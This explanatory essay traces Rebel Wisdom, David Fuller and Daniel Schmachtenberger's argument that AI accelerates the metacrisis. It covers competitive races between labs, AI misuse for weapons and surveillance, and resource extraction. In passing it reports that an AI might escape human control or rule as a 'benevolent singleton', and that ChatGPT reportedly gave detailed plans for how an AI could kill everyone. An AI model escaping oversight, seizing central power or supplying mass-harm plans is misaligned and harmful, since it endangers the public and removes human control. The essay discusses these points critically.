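# David Fuller, Rebel Wisdom and the idea that AI accelerates the metacrisis

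## Who is David Fuller, and what is the metacrisis?

David Fuller is a British journalist and documentary film-maker. He and the writer Alexander Beiner founded Rebel Wisdom, a media platform that published long interviews, films and courses from 2018 until the autumn of 2022. Several of its best-known guests believed that today's large dangers, such as climate change, political breakdown and new technology, have common causes, and that nobody can remove these dangers one at a time. The usual name for this claim is the metacrisis. According to this argument, artificial intelligence speeds up the effects those causes were already having.

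### From television news to sensemaking

By Rebel Wisdom's own account, Fuller worked for ten years as a reporter, producer and director at Channel 4 News, one of Britain's main evening news programmes. In 2008 he covered the revival of scientific research on psychedelic drugs, before any other mainstream television journalist. From 2011 he made documentaries for the BBC and Channel 4, mostly for the foreign-affairs series *Unreported World*. Beiner taught meditation and had co-founded a group called Open Meditation in 2012.

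The two founded the platform in late 2017 and launched it the next year. In a sketch in P2P Foundation's *Rebel Wisdom*, the writer Erik Haines says he thinks Fuller left broadcasting because he had decided that established news organisations could not handle the cultural and philosophical questions raised by the upheavals of 2016. Haines's reading fits the founders' own statement that "we can no longer trust the traditional media to make sense of the world".

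Their first major subject was Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist whose lectures and public quarrels made him famous in 2017 and 2018. The essayist Lyons, who writes under a pen name, called their 2018 documentary one of the first serious looks at him. Haines credits Fuller and Beiner with trying to understand Peterson as a phenomenon when most coverage defended or denounced him. The loose group of academics and podcasters around Peterson saw themselves as dissenters from mainstream opinion and became known as the Intellectual Dark Web.

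Over time the platform's focus moved from these personalities to the more general question of how people and societies work out what is true and what matters once they have stopped trusting the institutions that used to tell them. Fuller and Beiner called this work sensemaking. Haines describes it as drawing on cognitive science, meditation, bodily practice and unorthodox political analysis. They also sold an eight-week course in it, Sensemaking 101, which Fuller advertised on the podcast Other Life. The course promised to improve participants' judgment, thinking, speaking and relating.

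### Fuller as interviewer and curator

The fullest statement of the crisis under Fuller's name is Rebel Wisdom's founding text, credited jointly to him and Beiner. They describe "a civilisational-level crisis of ideas, as the old operating system breaks down". They say that the old gatekeepers are losing power, that social media has trapped many people in reaction and ideology, and that the remedy is honest conversation that engages body and intuition as well as intellect. In their account, technology feeds the reaction but also makes this new, longer kind of conversation possible. The founders were describing a breakdown in media and thought, and AI was not part of it. The wider idea of a set of linked global risks, including AI, came mainly from their guests.

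This matters when attributing views to Fuller. In its episode notes, Rebel Wisdom refers to "the conversation we have been curating", and curators vouch for the importance of what they select without vouching for its truth. When the platform released a two-part interview with the theorist Daniel Schmachtenberger in August 2022, it introduced his central argument in the notes with the words "As he describes it". Still, the interview runs to four and a half hours, and Schmachtenberger also taught on Sensemaking 101 and was on the bill of the platform's last festival. Fuller clearly thought the argument deserved a great deal of attention, but that doesn't show that he agreed with every step of it. Beiner's position is a separate question, since Beiner produced some of Rebel Wisdom's output, including a 2022 interview with Lyons.

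Schmachtenberger is the person most closely associated with the metacrisis. He and Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, co-founded the Consilience Project, which publishes work on civilisational risk. Tristan Harris directs the Center for Humane Technology and reached a mass audience with *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harm social media does to its users. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player from Britain, makes videos and podcasts about destructive competition. John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto who lectures on what he calls the meaning crisis, a widespread loss of the sense that life is coherent. Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist, argues that modern culture has come to rely on a narrow, literal-minded way of attending to the world that he links to the brain's left hemisphere.

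### Metacrisis and polycrisis

The metacrisis is the idea that separate global crises (ecological, political, technological) share underlying causes and that people cannot solve them one by one. The better-known term "polycrisis" refers to the way such crises interact. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze made it popular in 2022.

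*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, uses what is now the standard academic definition of a polycrisis, in which crises in several systems become causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. First, a stress builds up slowly inside a system. A fast-moving trigger then pushes the weakened system out of its working balance. The disturbance spreads to other systems through shared stresses, knock-on effects, and feedback that worsens the original disturbance.

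A virus, a war and a drought could start for unrelated reasons and still make a polycrisis once all three hit the same grain markets. Measures such as food stocks or spare hospital capacity can weaken the links between the crises in a polycrisis without addressing their causes. People who see a metacrisis think such measures can at best delay further crises, because the same source will go on producing them. Defenders of this view also have more to prove, since they have to name the shared cause and show it at work in each case.

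Even the lighter claim is open to doubt. *Polycrisis* (2026) recounts that Tooze himself had second thoughts in September 2025, asking why the markets had stayed "eerily calm" if everything was going wrong at once. Share prices track expected profits, so their calm is weak evidence about drought or war. But the question is a good one, because "worse than the sum of the parts" is a quantitative claim, and people who make it seldom propose a measure.

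### The origin of the word

The idea of a metacrisis is older than the word. In 1970 the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people concerned with long-run global problems, described a "meta-system of problems" that no one could break into separate, bounded tasks. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, credits a 2011 paper by Lane and van der Leeuw, "Innovation, Sustainability and ICT", with using the word first. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises have a common origin in a "social meta-crisis", which they located in the way modern society organises innovation.

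In *David Lane presentation at Future Technologies Conference, Budapest*, Lane (2012) described the mechanism behind that diagnosis. People design a new kind of artefact for some purpose, and organisations change to spread its use. Users then interact in new ways around it, which leads people to discover further purposes and design further artefacts for them. In one of his examples, antidepressants, new drugs accompanied new diagnoses, and the American psychiatric manual grew from 106 disorders in 1952 to 297 in 1994. Lane argued that an ideology has formed around this loop, in which growth is the aim of policy, innovation is the engine of growth, the market decides which innovations have value, and any firm or country that puts other values first falls behind. The last element is close to what Rebel Wisdom's guests later called a multipolar trap.

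The claim of first use does not hold up well, because the cyberneticist Michael Ben-Eli described a "meta-crisis" with one cause and many effects two years before Lane and van der Leeuw. He spoke at a meeting in St. Gallen, Switzerland, about the world financial crisis in the spring of 2009, and the *Integral Leadership Review* printed the talk that October as *The Cybernetics of Crisis and the Challenge of Sustainability* (Ben-Eli, 2009). He said that a "meta-crisis" deeper than the financial one was approaching, rooted in humanity's relationship to the planet. He treated climate change, ozone depletion, the loss of species and soils, and growing inequality as symptoms of institutions that keep applying rules suited to a world that no longer exists.

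The 2011 date can still be defended on one narrow ground. Ben-Eli used the word for the crisis of sustainability as a whole, whereas Lane and van der Leeuw used it for the source of several named crises. On that reading, they were the first to use it in exactly the later sense. But Ben-Eli had already used it for a crisis of global civilisation, and there may well be earlier cases still, because The Wider Angle's search covered academic databases, which are a poor place to look for a talk in a practitioners' magazine.

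The word "metacrisis" spread from a series of conferences and from theology, and neither text seems to have launched it. The conferences were on integral theory and critical realism, two philosophical systems that try to combine many levels of explanation. They led to a 2015 anthology whose editors preferred "metacrisis" because "polycrisis" left out the inner life. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Meta-Crisis*, Mervyn Hartwig and his co-authors write that the word covers "subjective as well as objective" dynamics, including how people interpret their situation. In theology, John Milbank and Adrian Pabst published a 2016 book on the "meta-crisis of liberalism", which traced economic and ecological damage to a view of human beings as detached individuals. Stein had taken part in the conferences, and Schmachtenberger worked closely with Stein. According to Reality Studies' *Explaining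 Polycrisis and Metacrisis*, the term then reached general use through the sensemaking community, with Harris among the main people spreading it.

### Rowson against a single meaning

Jonathan Rowson, a Scottish chess grandmaster who co-founded the London charity Perspectiva, has written more than almost anyone about what "metacrisis" means, but he has not settled on an answer. In *Tasting the Pickle*, Rowson (2021) complained that people used the word too loosely, but he also called the search for one definition "a kind of trap". He preferred to separate four strands. The first is the absence of any "we" able to act for humanity as a whole. The second is ways of knowing that defeat their own purposes. The third is a worldwide need for learning that no school system meets, and the fourth is a failure to imagine what life is for.

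Two years later, in Perspecteeva's *Prefixing the World* (2023), he offered a definition after all, though he warned that it might change. He described the metacrisis as a threat to truth, beauty and goodness that comes from a delusion, "our persistent misunderstanding, misvaluing, and misappropriating of reality". He added that Schmachtenberger uses the term "slightly differently", for the "generator functions" that underlie catastrophic risk: rivalry, exponential technology (technology whose power to create and to destroy keeps multiplying), and an economy that consumes the ecosystems it depends on.

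"Slightly" understates the difference. If the root is a misreading of reality, the remedy is education in a very broad sense, as Rowson says. But if it is rivalry, wiser people will keep losing to less scrupulous competitors until somebody changes the incentives. Rowson has a partial reply in the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who documented communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and water without ruining them. Such rules only work if people trust one another enough to keep them, so the explanation has to include character and culture. Ostrom's cases don't settle the hard question of whether that trust can extend from a village fishery to rival states.

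The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, a leading scholar of polycrisis, objected from the other side. In *Mind over matter?*, a published exchange with his colleague Shipman, he found Rowson's argument credible but worried that it came down to "ideas all the way down". Marxist critics think the root cause is capitalism. Rowson grants that they are probably right, but says that greed and delusion drive capitalism. If rival causes can be traced back to greed and delusion so easily, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his explanation. Schmachtenberger's version is easier to test, because one can check whether competitors in a particular industry push one another into risks that none of them wants.

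Several integral theorists have proposed a sensible-sounding compromise that admits both inner and outer causes. But the more independent causes a theorist admits, the weaker the claim that the crises share any, and the metacrisis starts to look like a polycrisis with psychological causes added.

Because of this disagreement, two people can both say that AI accelerates the metacrisis and mean quite different things. In 2023 Rowson listed AI among the troubles of the age as an "accelerating threat multiplier", something that makes existing dangers worse. Schmachtenberger counts exponential technology as one of the generators of the metacrisis, which makes AI part of the cause as well as the effects. Rebel Wisdom did not choose between these views. In August 2022 it asked, in its notes on the Schmachtenberger interviews, whether there are a few key factors to solve in order to avoid catastrophe.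 Six weeks later, in notes on a self-development coach, it referred to "the Meaning Crisis or Meta Crisis", as if the two were the same.

### The end of Rebel Wisdom

That coaching episode came out on 28 September 2022, the same day as an interview in which McGilchrist told Fuller that the situation was reaching a turning point. They were the podcast's last episodes. The founders planned a farewell festival, the Last Campfire, in London for 5 November.

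Fuller discussed the closure afterwards on Other Life's *how the intellectual dark web ended with david fuller*. According to the host's summary, he argued that "heterodoxy", the revolt against mainstream opinion that had been the platform's first subject, had exhausted itself. They also discussed Covid's effect on public intellectual life, whether Peterson and the podcaster Eric Weinstein had "lost the plot", and audience capture. All of this formed the background to the decision to close, and singling out one factor as the cause would oversimplify it. Fuller had raised related worries with the writer Meghan Daum on a podcast carried by Podbean, where they asked whether heterodoxy was becoming a "homodoxy" with its own conformity.

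Audience capture happens when followers shape a creator through what they reward. A broadcaster tries several subjects and makes more of whatever draws viewers and money, and the viewers who wanted something else drift away. Those who stay are more alike and quicker to punish a change of mind, so it becomes riskier for him to depart from his usual line. On 6 September 2022, three weeks before it stopped, Rebel Wisdom devoted an episode with Harris to the problem. Researchers have not settled how strong the effect is, and Jurg, Tuters and Picone still write of its "possibility" in *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!* (2024), a study of reactionary fandom on YouTube.

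Rebel Wisdom had found its first audience through Peterson, so the danger applied to it too. The danger also illustrated the larger argument about incentives on a small scale, because a creator who refuses to cater to the audience loses ground to one who does. Fuller had watched that happen to people he had interviewed. The Last Campfire took place less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly everything Rebel Wisdom published about AI dates from before the public had used ChatGPT.

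## How did Rebel Wisdom's guests fit AI into the metacrisis before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, Rebel Wisdom's guests treated AI as one of several powerful technologies that rival companies and states would develop faster than anyone could make them safe. The fullest statement of this argument is Schmachtenberger's, in the conversation "In Search of the Third Attractor". Rebel Wisdom released the first part on 16 August 2022 and the second, *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (Schmachtenberger, 2022), a week later.

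According to the platform's notes, which appear with chapter times in Civilization Emerging's *In Search of the Third Attractor, Daniel Schmachtenberger*, two of the most likely results of exponential technology are a chaotic breakdown and an oppressive system of control that somebody builds in response. Schmachtenberger asks what a third outcome would look like. The chapter list adds that competition stops anyone from holding back. The best source for his reasoning in his own words is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a long interview he gave the year before to the American AI researcher Lex Fridman.

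### More power in more hands

Schmachtenberger told Fridman that the problem began with the Second World War. Earlier civilisations had destroyed one another, but their neighbours survived, because nobody had a weapon that could make the whole planet unlivable until the atomic bomb. At first two superpowers had it, and now eight or nine countries do. Other weapons are much easier to make. A nuclear missile requires scarce uranium, difficult enrichment and advanced rocketry, whereas a commercial drone with a homemade incendiary bomb was enough, he said, to seriously damage a Ukrainian munitions factory. He called the result "decentralized catastrophe weapon capacity".

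By some measures, destructive power has fallen, not grown exponentially. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and fewer than 13,000 by 2022. Schmachtenberger's argument is stronger on access, since more countries have nuclear weapons than in 1950 and small groups can now buy tools that only armies used to own.

Fridman reasonably asked why people so rarely hurt large numbers of others if it is so easy to do. He suspected that people with the skill to do it seldom want to. Schmachtenberger agreed "a little bit", but answered that in a population of billions very few exceptions are enough, and that people can repurpose technology they could never have built. He added that the danger accumulates because a civilisation has to get through every year, indefinitely. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe comes to about 63% over a century, while a 0.1% chance comes to less than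 10%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the yearly risk and on whether better defences can keep reducing it.

Fridman also wondered whether people just find disasters easier to imagine than good outcomes. Schmachtenberger replied that destruction really is easier, because a demolition crew can bring down in minutes a building that took a year or two to put up. This is true of a building, but millions of people are repairing a civilisation all the time, so he would need a separate argument that damage will outpace repair.

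He distinguished harm that people intend, as in war, from harm that is a side effect of pursuing some other aim. As an example of a side effect, he said that Facebook's use of AI had damaged democracy without the company intending it. The AI chose the posts that kept people on the site longest, and these turned out to be the ones that played on their biases and group loyalties. This AI was a recommendation system that had already been running for years.

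### Multipolar traps and Moloch

Rebel Wisdom's guests used the idea of a multipolar trap to explain why nobody slows down even if everyone can see the danger. In such a trap, each competitor gains by doing what harms all of them, and any that stops alone loses out to the others. Many of the guests knew the idea from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where it stands for the cruelty of industrial civilisation.

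One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the waste wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, they each make $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off and makes $999, while the others drop to $699. They notice and switch theirs off too, until the lake is ruined again. None of the farmers wanted this, but any who kept their filters running would have gone broke sooner.

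Alexander thought such traps can stop short of their worst outcome, and he named four things that slow them down: spare resources, physical limits, firms' tendency to compete by giving people what they want, and coordination. He argued that technology weakens the physical limits and may one day make human workers and customers unnecessary, though it can also help people coordinate. On this account, AI could make a trap worse without having created it.

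The idea reached Rebel Wisdom by October 2020, when the platform used a clip from a Schmachtenberger talk called "Converting Moloch from Sith to Jedi" in a film about the British podcaster Brian Rose. A year later Beiner, not Fuller, interviewed Boeree about game theory. According to Rebel Wisdom's notes, she explained how Moloch helps us understand "existential risk and zero-sum games". In a zero-sum game, such as a hand of poker, one player wins exactly what the others lose, whereas in a multipolar trap the total shrinks, so everyone would gain from an agreement to stop.

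Some guests went further and treated the trap almost as a creature. In the notes to *The Great Simplification #20*, a 2022 conversation with Schmachtenberger, the podcaster Nate Hagens used "Superorganism", "Moloch" and "Egregore" as names for one dynamic, in which an economic system shapes the behaviour of the people inside it. In occult writing, an egregore is a group mind with a will of its own. The second part of the Rebel Wisdom conversation has an eight-minute chapter on egregores. The blogger BJ Campbell had already used the word with Fuller in December 2021, for the hive minds that he thought social media had created. The image of a creature explains nothing that the fish farmers' profits do not already explain, and it may lead people to think that no rule or treaty could help.

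Schmachtenberger applied the same logic to new technology. A rival who ignores the risks reaches the market before an inventor who takes the time to study them and design more carefully. The rival then collects the money and influence and leaves the public with the damage, partly because the law limits a company's liability. Schmachtenberger said military competition works similarly, because a defeated side that survives will copy the winner's technology, improve it and come back. He told Fridman that "every new type of technology" had set off an arms race.

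That is too strong, and his own best counterexample was the roughly 75 years without a war between superpowers. He credited mutual nuclear deterrence, trade that made war unprofitable, and bodies such as the United Nations. But he thought these arrangements could no longer be relied on. Two powers can deter each other fairly easily, but with many powers and many kinds of weapon, it is hard even to know whom to retaliate against. He also argued that growth through trade had used up natural resources and made supply chains fragile.

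Restraint has worked better since 1945 than this suggests. Deterrence did not collapse when the number of nuclear states rose from two to eight or nine, and India and Pakistan kept their 1999 war limited although both had nuclear weapons. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments also stopped producing most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This was easier because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Competitors can therefore hold back when somebody can detect cheating and penalize it.

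### An invented race between two labs

An invented example shows how much depends on those conditions. Two equally good AI labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or rush. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a lab that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. Each lab that rushes adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which neither lab gets the prize and both lose 100.

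If both labs are careful, each can expect 50. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then a 90% chance of winning the prize, for an expected gain of 81. Subtracting 10 for the 10% chance of losing 100 leaves 71. Its careful rival can expect 9 minus 10, or −1. If both rush, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each can expect 40 minus 20, or 20.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
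|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 50 each | A gets −1, B gets 71 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 71, B gets −1 | 20 each |

Lab A gains 21 by rushing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 71 instead of 50 if Lab B doesn't rush, and 20 instead of −1 if Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so even if neither lab is wicked or stupid, both rush and get 20 each instead of 50.

A penalty of more than 21 for rushing would end the trap if somebody enforced it every time. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 42. A promise not to rush would change nothing without inspection, because each lab would still gain 21 by breaking it.

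The labs would also stop racing if they thought a catastrophe would make each of them lose more than 310. Just below that figure, they would keep racing even though both could predict a loss. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 300 for each lab, each could expect to lose 20 when both rushed, but a lab that was careful while its rival rushed could expect to lose 21.

So the trap depends on what the competitors believe as well as on the rules. If Lab A rates the harm from a catastrophe at 400 and Lab B rates it at 100, Lab A will be careful and Lab B will rush, so the more optimistic lab decides how much risk both run. Schmachtenberger's claim that competition prevents restraint therefore also requires that nobody can enforce a penalty and that at least one serious competitor thinks the danger is tolerable. Both could well be true of AI, but they don't follow from competition alone.

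### Breakdown, control and a third attractor

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Schmachtenberger's two bad attractors are breakdown and authoritarian control. In *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, the writer Benjamin Life paraphrases why they are hard to escape: "the obvious cure for each failure drives you toward the other". For example, a government that fears home-made weapons will want to watch everybody, but people who fear such a government will try to weaken it, which makes the weapons harder to stop.

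The two are most closely linked where small groups can do enormous harm. Schmachtenberger told Fridman that it isn't enough for dangerous people to remain a tiny minority, and asked whether society could "bind that phenomena nearly completely". Preventing nearly all attacks by unknown individuals would require surveillance of nearly everyone. If only a few large organisations could build a dangerous technology, governments could watch them and leave everyone else alone. Whether AI leads towards mass surveillance therefore depends partly on how cheap dangerous systems become.

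In the Fridman interview, Schmachtenberger also discussed AI as an extreme form of central control. He said that many of the smartest people working on these risks saw no way out except "a benevolent AI singleton", a single AI system with power over everyone. Such a system would end multipolar traps by leaving only one player. He said he had "a different answer", which combined love with better social institutions. The second part of the Rebel Wisdom conversation has a chapter called "Benevolent dictatorship doesn't work".

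But it is much harder to show that the world is heading for one of these two outcomes than to show that both are dangerous. Many countries have lived for generations somewhere between chaos and tyranny, with imperfect elections, courts and police forces. Calling breakdown and control attractors requires evidence that this middle ground is becoming unstable, and that a society which moves a little towards either outcome will keep moving that way. New technology might have that effect. The historical evidence Schmachtenberger cited to Fridman, such as Joseph Tainter's work on the collapse of complex societies, shows that civilisations can fall, but also that others rose afterwards. Rebel Wisdom's own wording was more cautious than some later summaries, because it called these "two of the most likely outcomes" and did not rule out others.

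A third attractor would have to be stable without being either of these. Life describes it as a participatory civilisation that grows stronger under stress and spreads power and wisdom widely. This description lists desirable qualities but gives little detail about institutions. Schmachtenberger was more specific in two passages from part 1 quoted in a blog post, *Daniel Schmachtenberger and the third attractor* (2022). He started from the Dunbar number, an estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others. In a group of that size, everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Larger societies turned to "command and control hierarchies", and he traced many of today's problems to that change. He asked whether people could recreate the transparency, shared incentives and deterrence of a small tribe "at much much larger scales".

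These are sensible requests, and they match the example of the two labs, where reliable inspection and a large enough penalty end the race. But the tribe is a poor model for competing AI companies and states, which are more like separate tribes. Transparency and deterrence kept the peace within a tribe, but Schmachtenberger himself told Fridman that tribes had destroyed one another in war. Rowson's appeal to villages that manage a shared fishery has the same problem.

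Transparency on a global scale could also turn into the authoritarian control that he wants to avoid, depending on who can inspect whom. Two labs that admit an inspector answerable to both give up some secrecy, but an inspector who answers to nobody has unchecked power over them. Another Rebel Wisdom guest, the entrepreneur Jordan Hall, admitted that technology had not solved this problem by itself. In December 2021 Hall, who was deeply invested in the success of the blockchain-based internet known as Web3, discussed how early hopes that it would fix human coordination seemed to be failing.

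Schmachtenberger wanted to address catastrophic risks as a whole, not just those from a single technology. A biography that Rebel Wisdom printed in March 2020 credited him with finding a finite set of "generator functions" behind every catastrophic risk, "believed to be a complete set". Solving these would remove the need to work on each danger separately. If so, an AI treaty is at best a stopgap, and the important work is changing how people compete. But a list of past causes cannot establish that no new kind of cause will appear, and wrongly assuming the set is complete could lead people to neglect dangers that need their own solutions.

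### The wisdom gap

The guests also attributed the crisis to human beings gaining power faster than the wisdom to use it. Schmachtenberger told Fridman that people still make decisions about rivalry much as they did in the Stone Age, and that they must become "safe vessels for the amount of power we're getting". In the same interview, he said he wanted rapid progress in "social technologies", meaning the customs and institutions that guide the use of physical ones. Part 2 of the 2022 conversation has a chapter of more than 17 minutes called "Wisdom of Gods", followed by one on education.

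McGilchrist described the gap differently when Fuller interviewed him in September 2022. According to Rebel Wisdom's notes, he thought the dominance of the narrow "left brain" outlook had reached a crisis point. He saw the results in what he called a "war on reality" and in attacks on free speech. AI does not appear in the notes, though his argument could easily be extended to it, since a culture that mistakes calculation for understanding may hand decisions to machines that calculate.

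The two versions call for different remedies. McGilchrist wants people to perceive the world better, whereas Schmachtenberger also wants rules and incentives that work on people who don't perceive it better. The invented labs help show how much a change in people could achieve. If each lab gave its rival's gains and losses only a little over 41% of the weight it gave its own, it would choose to be careful whatever the other lab did. But if only one lab changes, it ends up with −1 while its selfish rival gets 71, and in a real industry investors would soon notice the difference.

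Wisdom can also mean judging danger correctly. A lab that realized it would lose more than 310 in a catastrophe would slow down out of self-interest, but here too the risk remains if even one lab is optimistic. Greater wisdom makes it easier to agree on rules, because more people will see the need for them and follow them, but the rules are still needed as long as the prize goes to whoever ignores the danger.

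### How much of this was about AI?

AI took up a small part of the 2022 conversation. Its chapter in part 1 lasts 9 minutes and 34 seconds out of 2 hours and 45 minutes, or about 6%, not counting any passing mentions in other chapters. The two chapters on multipolar traps last almost 29 minutes in total, and biotechnology, the only other technology with its own chapter, got a little over five minutes. The AI chapter comes directly between biotechnology and multipolar traps, which may suggest that AI was treated as one more example of a dangerous race. The Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the year before has no chapter named after AI.

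The rest of Rebel Wisdom's podcast shows the same priorities. Its catalogue lists 214 episodes from July 2018 to September 2022, and no description presents AI as the main subject. The words "artificial intelligence" occur only in the chapter list for the Schmachtenberger conversation. The catalogue omits films that appeared only on YouTube, and a guest may have discussed AI in an episode on something else. Technology was a frequent topic. In July 2020, for example, Fuller and Harris discussed how companies that sell attention change the people who use their products. These companies rely heavily on AI systems to hold people's attention, but the episode notes describe the problem as one of business incentives.

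In February 2021 Rebel Wisdom interviewed the British science writer Tom Chivers, whose book *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* is largely about a community that feared superintelligent machines. A *New York Times* article on Alexander's blog prompted the interview, which, according to the notes, was about the crisis in journalism and its tensions with the tech industry. By contrast, in May 2023 Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) spent a whole conversation, *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, on how AI might accelerate the metacrisis.

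## What changed after ChatGPT?

### Fuller after Rebel Wisdom

There is no known article, film or interview from 2023 to 2026 in which Fuller gives his own view of AI. He may well have one, but it can't be inferred from what his former guests later said. The summary of the interview he gave Other Life after closing Rebel Wisdom doesn't list AI among the subjects. A February 2025 copy of Rebel Wisdom's YouTube page shows five videos, all about two years old.

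Beiner's later work isn't evidence of Fuller's opinions either. Beiner's film *Leviathan* came out in 2025. Leviathan, like Moloch, is a name from the Hebrew Bible, where it belongs to a sea monster. In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used it for the all-powerful state that people accept to escape constant conflict.

The argument that AI accelerates the metacrisis developed after 2022 without any visible contribution from Fuller, mostly in Schmachtenberger's conversations with other hosts.

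### From one danger to an accelerant

Four months after ChatGPT's release, AI had a much larger place in those conversations. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (Boeree and Schmachtenberger, 2023) runs 91 minutes, and the four chapters with AI in their titles take up almost 23 minutes, or about a quarter, up from 6% in part 1 of the Rebel Wisdom conversation. One of the four is titled "AI Accelerates Existing Systemic Issues".

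They also explained the economy with a thought experiment from AI research, in which a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. According to *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, a summary of the video, Schmachtenberger thinks the world economy already behaves like this, except that it turns nature, labour and ideas into money.

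Schmachtenberger explained the reasoning at greater length in May 2023, in a conversation with Hagens that lasted more than three hours. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom as knowing what the chosen goals and measurements leave out. For example, an agency that fights hunger may have to show each year how many people it has fed. It can improve that number with fertilisers that ruin soil and kill sea life. Even staff who aren't greedy may do this, because they could lose their funding if they don't.

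Competition then spreads any technology that gives its users an advantage. Schmachtenberger's example was the plough. A people who revered the buffalo might refuse to whip an ox all day, but they would grow less food than their neighbours, have fewer children and eventually lose a war. He said such a technology becomes "obligate", because those who refuse it lose their say in what happens next.

In his view, AI differs from earlier tools because it can improve nearly all of them. A nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at genetic engineering, whereas computation can improve drones, drugs, propaganda and the chips that run AI. People will therefore use AI to pursue their existing goals, and if those goals were already causing the metacrisis, AI will speed it up. He called AI "an accelerant" to the other risks, but counted an AI that sets its own goals and escapes human control as a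 separate risk within the metacrisis.

ChatGPT probably changed Schmachtenberger's audience more than his views. Hagens recalled that when they first met, three years earlier, Schmachtenberger was already concentrating on existential risks, particularly AI. In 2023 they interrupted a series on other subjects because AI was in the news. Hagens said he had changed his own mind, and apologised for having thought that limits on energy and resources mattered much more than AI.

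The argument is incomplete because AI also speeds up work on remedies. Schmachtenberger agreed that it might help cure cancers, improve batteries and design better crops. He expected the harm to outweigh these benefits because benefits are usually direct and easy to measure, while damage tends to come later and fall on somebody else. Developers who ignore the risks can also spend their early profits on lobbying, while those who study them end up running "tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to". This is a good reason to expect too little caution, but it isn't enough to work out how much faster the harm will grow than the remedies.

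### Mines, oil wells and data centres

Schmachtenberger and Hagens's most developed example is resource extraction. Mining companies leave some deposits alone because mining them would cost slightly more than the metal is worth. If AI lowers the cost, Schmachtenberger said, they will open new mines. Hagens linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, so people use it for more things, and total use can rise.

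Whether total energy use rises depends on demand. If AI cuts the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper by 10% and output grows by 5%, total energy use still falls by 5.5%. Output has to grow by more than 11% before energy use rises. As evidence, Hagens said that energy efficiency had improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use rose by 63%. But the world's population grew by about half in that time, which could account for most of the increase. His figures fit the paradox but don't show that efficiency caused the growth in energy use.

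When Schmachtenberger and Hagens returned to the subject in July 2024, they could point to oil companies that were already using AI to analyse seismic records and find deposits more cheaply, and to Microsoft, which was selling services designed for the industry. Schmachtenberger said that 92% of oil companies had major contracts with AI companies. Even if that is right, the number of contracts doesn't measure how much extra oil was extracted.

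He divided AI's environmental impact into three circles. The innermost is the electricity, water, land and chip metals that AI itself consumes. He said the world's data centres used more energy than all but 16 countries. That comparison works for electricity but not for energy as a whole, and AI accounted for only part of the data centres' use. The second circle is AI's use in mining, oil and other polluting industries. The third is the growth of the whole economy, since people who earn more from software still spend the money on flights, houses and other things that take energy to provide.

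Schmachtenberger thought the first circle was the least important, though it is by far the easiest to measure. His case for the third relied on forecasts of trillions of dollars in new growth and on the assumption that energy use would keep rising with income.

He was also too quick to dismiss clean energy. He observed that fossil fuel use had risen almost every year despite decades of climate policy, and concluded that these efforts had not even slowed the increase. That doesn't follow, because use might have risen faster without solar panels and wind farms. His proposed remedy is more convincing. He suggested an international agreement that would require somebody to shut down a megawatt of fossil power for each new megawatt of renewable power. Such a rule would stop efficiency gains from turning into extra consumption, whatever the size of the Jevons effect.

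### Weapons, lies and surveillance

AI could also give more people dangerous abilities. Schmachtenberger said in 2023 that people who want to commit mass violence often lack the technical skill or the ability to organise others, and that this had protected everyone else. A tool that supplies the skill would weaken that protection. A model that searches a chemical database for medicines can also search it for poisons, and software that makes supply chains efficient can also find the best place to disrupt them.

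The chemical example had already happened. In 2022 scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed the safety setting of their drug-discovery model. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them, and making a nerve agent requires ingredients, equipment and practice that a list of molecules doesn't provide.

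Schmachtenberger's own test was weaker evidence. He told Hagens in 2024 that he and others had asked ChatGPT how an AI could kill everybody, and that it had given "very detailed plans". But a chatbot can write detailed plans for almost anything, including plans that wouldn't work. He also repeated ChatGPT's estimate that a version of itself on an advanced quantum computer would be millions of times as intelligent as a human, though nobody had measured this.

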